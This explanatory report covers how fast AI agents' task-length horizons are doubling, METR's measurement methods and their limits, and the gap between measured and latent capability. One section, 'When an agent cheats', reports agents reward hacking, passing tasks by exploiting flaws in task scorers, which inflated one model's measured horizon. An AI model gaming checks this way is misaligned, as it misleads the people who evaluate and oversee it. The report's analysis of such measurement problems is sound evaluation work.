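# How fast language-model capabilities are doubling, and how much more existing models could do with better elicitation

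## What do a capability doubling time and elicitation mean?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large number of examples to predict text. People use these models to answer questions, write software and carry out multi-step tasks. A model's capability is what it can do on a given kind of task under stated conditions. The capability of the best models has grown so quickly that researchers often describe the growth by its doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. "Every six months" is a common shorthand for the pace.

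One question is whether the size of task that the best models can complete will keep doubling every few months. The other is how much more an existing model could do with better prompts, better tools, more attempts or a little extra training. Researchers call this work elicitation. The two questions are hard to separate because every measurement of a model depends on how people run it.

### How developers make a model, and how people run it

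Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and each time the model predicts badly, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers measure training compute, the amount of computation used in training, in arithmetic operations, and the largest runs now probably exceed 10<sup>26</sup>.

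Everything after that is post-training. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a comparatively small set of examples, such as radiological images for a medical product. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts it to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer. Post-training also produces "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer.

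Running a finished model is called inference, and the computing power it takes is inference compute. A reasoning model that writes more steps uses more inference compute and often does better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces results for the model s1, whose scores on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions rose substantially when experimenters let it compute for longer without changing its weights.

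A model on its own only turns an input into an output. To fix a bug or search the web, it needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A model and its scaffold together are called an agent, and most of the figures below describe agents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came mostly from larger models and more pretraining, while recent ones have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute. Part of the progress therefore now happens after pretraining, the most expensive stage.

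### What a test shows and what the model could do

Models were bad at adding large numbers, for example, until people prompted them to work step by step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that performance then jumped, whereas one might have expected it to improve gradually as developers built bigger models. A tester who had used only the plain prompt would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't add large numbers.

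In this report, latent capability means what a trained model could do if people prompted, equipped or lightly tuned it as well as possible. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and the performance that better elicitation would show. Nobody observes latent capability directly. If a model succeeds at a task, it can do that task at least sometimes, but a model that fails may still succeed under other conditions. This is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to show with high confidence that a system cannot perform some dangerous task.

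The line between elicitation and ordinary training is partly a convention. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model, which could be described as either drawing out an ability or teaching one. In this report, it counts as elicitation because it needs no new large training run. Training a new model with substantially more computing power than the last one counts as a scale-up.

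The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the opposite problem, that systems often do better in controlled tests than in practical use. The same model can score below its best on a test and still do worse at office work than its score suggests, because the test left out most of what makes office work hard.

### The arithmetic of doubling

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of 2<sup>12/*d*</sup>. The exponent is simply the number of doublings that fit into twelve months. Modest-looking differences in *d* become very large ones in the result:

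| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.6× | 4× |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 35× |
| 6 months | 4× | 64× |
| 4 months | 8× | 512× |
| 3.6 months | 10× | about 1,000× |

The formula also gives the doubling time from the annual growth rate. A quantity that grows by a factor *g* each year doubles every 12 × log 2 / log *g* months, so one that grows 5× a year doubles every 5.2 months.

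Most of the debate concerns a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated rate, usually half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings, in a little over six years, which is one doubling every six months or slightly more.

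Two endpoints are a poor basis for a trend, though, and o3 lies above the line. A fit to all the leading models in between gives a doubling time of 207 days, just under seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. That interval corresponds to growth of about 2.9× to 4.6× per year. The 2025 data are therefore compatible with a doubling time of either six or seven months.

### Where "every six months" comes from

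The best-known source is Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, who has used the six-month figure at least three times, though not always for the same quantity. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Ignite* reports that at the company's Ignite conference in Chicago he compared AI with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years (often restated as computing performance doubling every 18 months). He said AI performance had once doubled every 18 months and now doubled every six months or so. In January 2025, according to a transcript of his *Bangalore AI Tour Keynote* (Nadella, 2025), he said that the doubling time for *capacity* had fallen from 18 months to six, and he linked this to deep neural networks, graphics chips and pretraining. On Microsoft's earnings call for the third quarter of its 2025 fiscal year, he told investors that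 "model capabilities are doubling in performance every six months". He did not name a benchmark or a unit in any of these passages.

The Bangalore version closely resembles a published result about training compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much computing power it took to train each of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Before 2010 the amount doubled about every 21 months, roughly in step with Moore's law. From 2010 to early 2022 it doubled every 5.7 months. It is impossible to tell from Nadella's remarks whether he had this paper in mind, but the dates and the pace match.

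Even for compute, there were other defensible estimates besides six months. An earlier analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI found a doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, based on only 15 systems. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the difference to small samples and the assumption of a single trend. Looking separately at the very largest models, which companies began to train in late 2015, they found that compute doubled only about every 10 months. They had just 16 such models and warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise.

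The present rate is a little faster than the slogan. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field's inputs and outputs, estimates in *Trends in AI* that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is 4× to 6× a year, or a doubling time of 4.6 to 6 months.

"Capability doubling time" can reasonably refer to at least two quantities. One is training compute, which has doubled every five to six months for more than a decade. Another is the length of software task that an agent can complete, which METR first estimated was doubling about every seven months. In a January 2026 update, METR kept the seven-month estimate for the whole period since 2019 but found a doubling time of 89 days, about three months, for the period since 2024.

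### Why one doubling is not another

Training compute is an input to model development, while task length is a measure of the resulting model's capability. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in compute since 2010 to higher spending, with better hardware in a smaller role. A company can double its compute by buying and running twice as much hardware, but that doesn't guarantee a doubling in the length of task the model can complete.

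Training compute and capability can even move in opposite directions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. More efficient methods explain the difference. Researchers account for these with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better training methods. The report cites a 2024 study that put those gains at 2× to 6× a year. Raw compute grows 5× a year, so effective compute grows 10× to 30× a year, doubling every 2.4 to 3.6 months. At the older seven-month pace, effective compute therefore doubled two or three times for each doubling of task length. That ratio is a rough coincidence of trends and may not hold, but it is a reason not to equate twice the compute with twice the ability.

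A time horizon measures task length in human working time, so doubling it doesn't mean a model is twice as intelligent. Going from two-second to four-second tasks counts as one doubling, the same as going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. The horizon also depends on the required success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50%, although both doubled at nearly the same pace. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) expresses this gap as a delay. If the doubling time is seven months, tasks that a model completes half the time today should be ones a later model completes 80% of the time in about 14 months.

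The time a task takes a person is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a machine. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that some simple spatial puzzles are quick for people but hard for AI systems, while other tasks are the reverse. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that in 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model, could often complete coding tasks that take a person 50 minutes, but failed almost completely at visual puzzles that a person often solves in a few minutes. The example is dated, but the essay also argues that AI may improve at different rates on different kinds of work, just as solar panels and wind turbines have fallen in price at different speeds. A doubling time for software therefore need not apply to other kinds of work.

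Some measures of capability have no constant doubling time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. A score that gains a fixed amount each year takes longer and longer to double. Progress across the same models therefore looks exponential on METR's scale and linear on Epoch's, and both descriptions are right because a doubling time describes progress on one particular scale.

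### How the two questions connect

Each point on a capability trend reflects both a model and the evaluators' effort to get good work out of it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how evaluators first try the model on a small set of development tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and adjust for spurious failures. They then run the larger set of tasks that produces the published figure. If scaffolds and evaluators' skills improve from year to year, the trend line rises because of those improvements as well as better models.

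METR was able to measure the effect of changing the setup when it moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to an open-source framework called Inspect. On the same tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes under the old setup and 78 under the new one. At seven months per doubling, that difference equals about two months of progress. METR took the result as reasonable evidence that o3 and one other model, GPT-4o, were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. For o3, the difference almost vanished on the enlarged set of tasks (116 minutes against 119). Both setups were competent, so comparing them gives little indication of how far either is from the best possible one.

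The gains from better models and better elicitation multiply, so their doublings add. In an invented example, the best measured horizon goes from 60 minutes to 240 in a year, a doubling every six months, and this year's scaffold would have raised last year's model from 60 minutes to 90. Elicitation then accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the model for the remaining 2.7, so the models' own doubling time is about eight and a half months. The two are harder to separate in real cases, because a new scaffold may help only a model strong enough to use it.

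An elicitation gap distorts the trend only if the gap changes over time. If evaluators always measured half of the horizon that a model could reach, every point would be too low by the same factor and the doubling time would still be correct. A shrinking gap makes progress look faster than the growth in latent capability, and a widening gap makes it look slower. Kwa and colleagues used similar reasoning when they argued that their forecast of agents doing days or weeks of software work within a decade would hold even if their absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten.

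For someone who wants to know what a particular model can do now, its level of capability matters as much as the rate of growth. The doubling time converts the gap between a model's test result and what it could do with better elicitation into months of progress. If better elicitation could make a model's horizon four times longer, the model is two doublings ahead of its test result. That is 14 months of apparent progress without any scale-up if the doubling time is seven months, or eight months if it is four.

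## How is the length of task a model can do measured?

Kwa and colleagues estimated AI agents' time horizons by timing people on a set of software tasks, having the agents attempt the same tasks many times, and fitting a curve to each agent's results. METR has since enlarged the set of tasks twice and corrected the curve once. The procedure works fairly well for comparing models, but much worse for estimating the best current model's horizon in hours, mostly because METR has few long tasks and even fewer measured human times for them.

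### The tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps in a programmer's work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from four file names. METR added these to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 tasks, nearly all from a collection called HCAST, take between one minute and 30 hours. The last seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and METR rates them all at eight hours.

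One nine-minute task requires the agent to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task requires it to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task requires it to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30 by writing code for graphics chips. Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes a task near the top of the range, in which the agent has to match payments that arrive from different time zones and in different currencies, without processing any of them twice. That task has a 3,000-word specification and a human time of 23 hours 37 minutes in METR's data.

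A program scores every attempt. Many tasks have a natural pass or fail, and for the others METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Some tasks belong to families of close variants, so Kwa and colleagues weighted each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Nine variants of one task then count as much as three unrelated tasks.

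### The human times

METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These professionals had about five years of experience on average and knew the field but not the particular task. A task's human time is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. If one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long, because two hours is twice the first time and half the second.

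METR's human times leave out failed attempts, and on HCAST and RE-Bench people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. If the people who failed would have needed longer than the people who succeeded, the human times are too short. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reanalyses the data and reports that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

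For 21 of the original tasks, METR had no human times and used its researchers' estimates. The share of tasks without measured times has since grown. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that experts supplied the times for 29% of the tasks in the January 2026 suite because METR could not get valid measurements (for example, because too few people succeeded).

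The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed doing it. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR based its results on an exceedingly small and biased sample of its own peers. The sample is small, at about four attempts per task. As for bias, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. A four-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled newcomer four hours, and someone who already knows the code might finish them in well under an hour.

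An error that is the same for every task has little effect on the trend, as with a constant elicitation gap. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that varies with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR's stronger baseliners (the people it timed) took the harder tasks, the human times for long tasks would be too short. Recent models' measured horizons would then also be too short, and progress would have been faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

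### From success rates to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, which comes to roughly 1,360 attempts per agent. They then fitted a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

*P*(success) = σ(*β* × (log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns any number into a probability. For a task as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. The fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the agent's record.

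Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, makes a good worked example. On the original suite, METR gave it a 50% horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the whole curve:

- A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386.
- Going from 27 minutes to 289 takes log<sub>2</sub>(289/27) = 3.42 doublings.
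- *β* is therefore 1.386/3.42, or about 0.41.

Each doubling of task length multiplies Opus 4.5's odds of success by e<sup>−0.41</sup>, or about two-thirds. The odds are even at 4 hours 49 minutes and 2 to 3 at twice that length, which is a 40% success rate. Success therefore declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp cutoff near five hours. On this curve, the model fails one in five tasks that take a person just under half an hour and completes almost a third of those that take 19 hours.

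METR also leaves the agent's running time out of the horizon calculation, so a model could in principle complete a task that takes a human five hours in ten minutes.

### From horizons to a trend

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the date its developer announced the model, then fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that these dates aren't used to estimate the horizons. The method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially, so it is an empirical finding that they nearly do.

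Kwa and colleagues tested how much their result depends on the particular tasks and runs by resampling their data 10,000 times. Each time, they picked task families at random, then tasks within them, then runs, and refitted everything. Each model's horizon varied widely, but the errors were mostly shared across models, because a sample with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon. They were therefore more confident in the slope of the trend line than in any single model's horizon.

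### Do agents have a half-life?

METR's curve has two adjustable numbers per agent. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that one number does about as well on the early data. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, with minutes measured in human working time. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive sample:

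*P*(success) = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

If a long task is a chain of steps and failing any one of them ruins the task, the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work only a quarter of the time.

Under this formula, the 80% horizon is always ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR first published, the measured ratio was 15 minutes to 59, or 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. For Opus 4.5 the formula gives an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes that METR reported. The two curves agree at the 50% horizon and nowhere else:

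| Human time for the task | METR's curve for Opus 4.5 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour 33 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% | 25% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 31% | 6% |

Opus 4.5 fails more short tasks and completes more long ones than it would at a constant failure rate, so task length predicts its success less well than the half-life formula implies.

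The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for a model. Ord anticipated this in a footnote: if some tasks carry a higher risk of failure per minute than others, the average success rate falls more slowly with task length than any single exponential. For example, a hypothetical agent with a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 24 hours on the other half would have an overall 50% horizon of about 205 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 41 minutes. The ratio is 0.20, even though the failure rate is constant within every task. The mismatch for Opus 4.5 is therefore compatible with a constant failure rate within each task, but it means that one half-life cannot describe the agent on the whole suite. It also means that a model's 50% horizon alone isn't enough to work out its reliability on short tasks.

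The ratio has also been falling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR figures of 20 minutes to 92 for o3 and 25 to 137 for GPT-5, which are ratios of 0.22 and 0.18. The ratio for Opus 4.5 is 0.09. I think it is at most partly right that newer models are getting better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, because the 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 is so uncertain. Its 95% interval ran from 110 minutes to 1,268, and at the low end the ratio would be 27 minutes to 110, or about 0.25, which is higher than o3's.

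Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's method, which fits a separate *β* for each model, with a version that uses the same *β* for all of them. On tasks not used in the fitting, the shared version did better on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. A shared *β* makes the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon the same for every model, so some of the apparent fall in that ratio is probably noise in the separate slopes. The ratio would very likely still be below 0.32, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across their models.

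Nguyen and Fithian then dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that it is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes is also hard to estimate precisely, because in that range a small change in success rate corresponds to a large change in minutes.

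Horizon estimates at high reliability depend even more on the choice of curve. For Opus 4.5, METR's curve implies a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, whereas the half-life formula gives about 4 minutes. Both estimates are very uncertain. Kwa and colleagues said that their dataset was too limited to measure even 95% horizons with confidence.

### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, usually because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily get credit without doing the work. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

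The additional long tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, whose upper end went from 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one. The estimate rose from 289 minutes to 320. Estimates for other models changed more. GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes these changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. Most of the new values lay within the old intervals, but horizons from different suites are clearly not interchangeable. The estimated pace of progress also increased, because estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones.

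The long tasks in METR's suite matter most for measuring the newest models, but few of them have measured human times. METR had measured times for six of the 14 long tasks in the original suite, and for only five of the 31 in the new one. The times for the other 26 are estimates.

### Where the suite runs out

To find a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model mostly completes and longer ones that it mostly fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on what it could do.

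Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and says she doesn't take the specific number literally. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, so this one release more than reversed the gain in precision from Time Horizon 1.1. David Rein, also at METR, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

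A hypothetical example shows why the estimates become so unstable. Suppose a model completes 65% of eight-hour tasks and METR has no tasks longer than that to test it on. With *β* at 0.4, the fitted curve reaches 50% at about 23 hours. If the model completes 75% instead, the curve reaches 50% at 54 hours. In a group of 31 long tasks, that difference is about three tasks. The horizon also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. At a 65% success rate, raising *β* from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the horizon from 23 hours to 16.

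METR first published a horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes for Opus 4.6. In March 2026 it corrected a problem in its statistical modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours, although the model's results on the tasks had not changed. The correction is small next to the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but two and a half hours is about the entire horizon of the best models in mid-2025.

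By May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", it regarded any measurement above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects the trend forward to horizons of a working month and a working year, leaves models with such measurements out of its fit. This avoids relying on unreliable measurements, but dropping models because their scores are high can pull the fitted line down, and it removes the most recent evidence about whether the trend is changing.

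Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite still has plenty of room to measure models at 80% or 95% success. He is right about 80%, since METR's first estimate of the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was only about an hour, and the suite has many tasks longer than that. At 95%, the number and quality of the tasks limit the measurement, rather than their length. If one task in twenty has a faulty scorer, even a perfect model only just reaches 95%.

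### When an agent cheats

An agent sometimes passes a task without doing it, by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking, and METR has to decide how to count such runs.

How METR scored cheating mattered more than anything else in its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It reported three values, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on the scoring. Counting cheating runs as failures must give the lowest value and counting them as successes the highest, while leaving them out would give something in between. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider the figures robust, and two of the three are far above 16 hours, the point at which it stops trusting the suite.

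There is a case for counting runs in which the agent cheats as failures, for counting them as successes, and for leaving them out. Counting them as failures makes sense if the question is how often the agent does what the user wanted, but it can understate what the model is able to do, because an agent that took a shortcut might also have managed the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and partly measures how easy the scorer is to fool. Leaving them out works only if the agent, without cheating, would have done about as well on those runs as on the rest. If agents cheat mostly on tasks that are too hard for them, the remaining runs are on easier tasks and the measured time horizon is too long.

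I would treat the 11.3 hours as a rough lower estimate, since cheating earned no credit, and put little weight on the other two. Running the model again in a setup where cheating is harder, or where the instructions rule it out more clearly, would better show what it can do. The difference between the two results would be part of the elicitation gap.

### Tasks that take weeks

METR has responded to the ceiling by adding longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented results on a new set, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The longest tasks in TH2 would take a person about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. The lengths of the added tasks are estimates, and some of the new tasks are more open-ended than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable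 Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

METR probably estimates how long people take on very long tasks because measuring it would take too much work. The 2,529 hours of human work behind the original suite would cover about a dozen attempts at a single 200-hour task. If people failed as often as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, only about six of those attempts would produce a usable time.

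The longer tasks should give METR more time, though perhaps not much. The original suite had tasks of up to 30 hours, and METR later put the limit for reliable readings at 16 hours, about half of that. If the same proportion holds for TH2, its readings will become unreliable at around 100 hours, between two and three doublings above 16. At one doubling every four months, models would go from 16 hours to 100 in less than a year.

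Using estimated times can also distort the trend, by making the error larger for some task lengths than for others. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks are twice the true times, while its measured times for the short tasks are right, a model that can do the long tasks will appear one doubling ahead of where it really is.

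## How fast has measured capability been doubling?

The best models' time horizons have doubled about every three to four months since 2024. Over the whole period from 2019 to 2025 they doubled about every six and a half months, which METR rounds to seven. METR's estimates depend on which models and tasks they cover:

| Models released | Tasks | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Original suite | 196 days | 162–223 days |
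| 2023–2025 | Original suite | 165 days | 129–211 days |
| 2023–2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 days |
| 2024–2025 | Original suite | 109 days | none given |
| 2024–2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | none given |
| Up to November 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 and TH2 | 3.6 months (110 days) | 2.1–4.9 months (64–149 days) |

The first five rows come from METR's January 2026 update. The last is the November 2026 estimate by Kinniment and colleagues, who combined the existing tasks with the longer ones in TH2. Their interval is very wide, since a doubling time of 4.9 months means that horizons grow 5.5× a year, while 2.1 months means 52×. It still excludes six months, so the popular claim that capabilities double every six months is now probably too slow for this kind of task.

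### Why the answer moves

The start date matters because progress between 2023 and 2025 was uneven. On the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and the November 2023 version had 3.6. GPT-4o only reached about 5 minutes in May 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reached 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 in November. Drawing a straight line from each of the earlier models to Opus 4.5 gives quite different rates:

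| Starting model | Horizon | Doubling time to Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 151 days |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 3.6 minutes | 116 days |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 minutes | 93 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes | 113 days |

Horizons hardly grew in the 14 months from March 2023 to May 2024. A line that starts in May 2024 leaves out this flat stretch and gives the fastest rate of the four. METR's own estimates use all the leading models rather than two endpoints, but they also depend on the start date, which is a large part of why the estimate since 2024 is so much faster than the one since 2023.

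The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 were released 749 days apart. Their horizons on the original suite were 8.5 and 289 minutes, which is a doubling every 147 days. On the new suite they were 3.6 and 320 minutes, or a doubling every 116 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it added them without a rigid selection rule.

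METR points out that the new doubling time since 2023 is within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This is limited reassurance, because that interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites have 155 tasks in common. Changing about a third of the tasks in the suite was enough to shorten the doubling time by a fifth.

The set of models also changed. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, 11 of which were state of the art at release. It had no new measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it used their old values to extend the new trend back to 2019. The doubling time for the full period was still 196 days, though the points fit a straight line slightly less well.

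Estimates over short windows are especially sensitive to single models. In August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. METR later used the same suite to estimate a doubling time of 109 days for the two years together, shorter than either of those figures. Opus 4.5 and other late-2025 models account for some of the difference. Splitting the data by calendar year may account for more, because a jump between the last model of one year and the first of the next can be left out of both years' estimates.

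### A speed-up, or one faster line since 2024?

The change of pace around 2024 is probably real. Horizons doubled about every 7.3 months between GPT-2, which had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019, and GPT-4. At that rate, the best model would have reached about 80 minutes by November 2025. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes, and even the low end of its interval is 170. Catching up after the flat period in 2023 therefore explains only part of the faster growth.

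Part of the speed-up may also come from the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AI models than 2-minute tasks. The best models crossed that range between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when horizons doubled every 80 days, so a modest improvement in ability could have produced much of that growth. Above that range, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the doubling time was 113 days. That is slower than METR's headline figure of 89 days, but still nearly twice as fast as the earlier pace.

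It is harder to tell whether progress has sped up again since then. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with more than twice the horizon, which would be exceptionally fast growth if it continued. But the low end of its interval is 5.3 hours, almost exactly the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the comparison is also compatible with no growth.

Kinniment and colleagues report that a naive extrapolation from the November 2026 results reaches 200-hour tasks in July 2027. Working backwards from mid-July at 3.6 months per doubling puts their trend line at about 44 hours in late November 2026, about eight times Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes a year earlier. That is a doubling every 3.9 months. Doubling every 89 days over the same year would have brought horizons to about 90 hours.

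So the last year of progress looks like a continuation of the faster pace since 2024, with no further acceleration. This check is rough because it compares one model's measurement with a point on a fitted line, and because the later figure depends on TH2, whose long tasks mostly have estimated human times. The 44 hours would have to be wrong by about a factor of two for the result to match 89 days.

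METR has also tested which curve best fits the trend. According to its time-horizon page, an exponential fitted the data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Those data include little of the faster period and can't show whether progress accelerated in 2026. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data greatly change the predicted ceiling.

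There is some evidence of acceleration from models that the public cannot use. METR found that Anthropic's internal benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this index in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He argues that public models alone could fit a constant rate of progress with a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, but that this reading fails once unreleased models are included. One company's index may not match the time horizons of the best public models from all companies.

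### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI is useful as a second opinion because it covers many more kinds of test than METR's suite. It also shows a change of pace, with the best score rising roughly twice as fast from early 2024 as it had before. Since September 2024 it has risen by a steady 14 points a year. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By November 2026, newer versions of the first two, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, had the top scores, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

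These points have no meaningful doubling time because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. At 14 points a year, going from 166 to 332 would take about 12 years. If Epoch had set the scale 100 points lower, the same model would score 66, and its score would double in less than five years. The index measures differences between scores, much as a rise of ten degrees Celsius means the same thing wherever it starts, although 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

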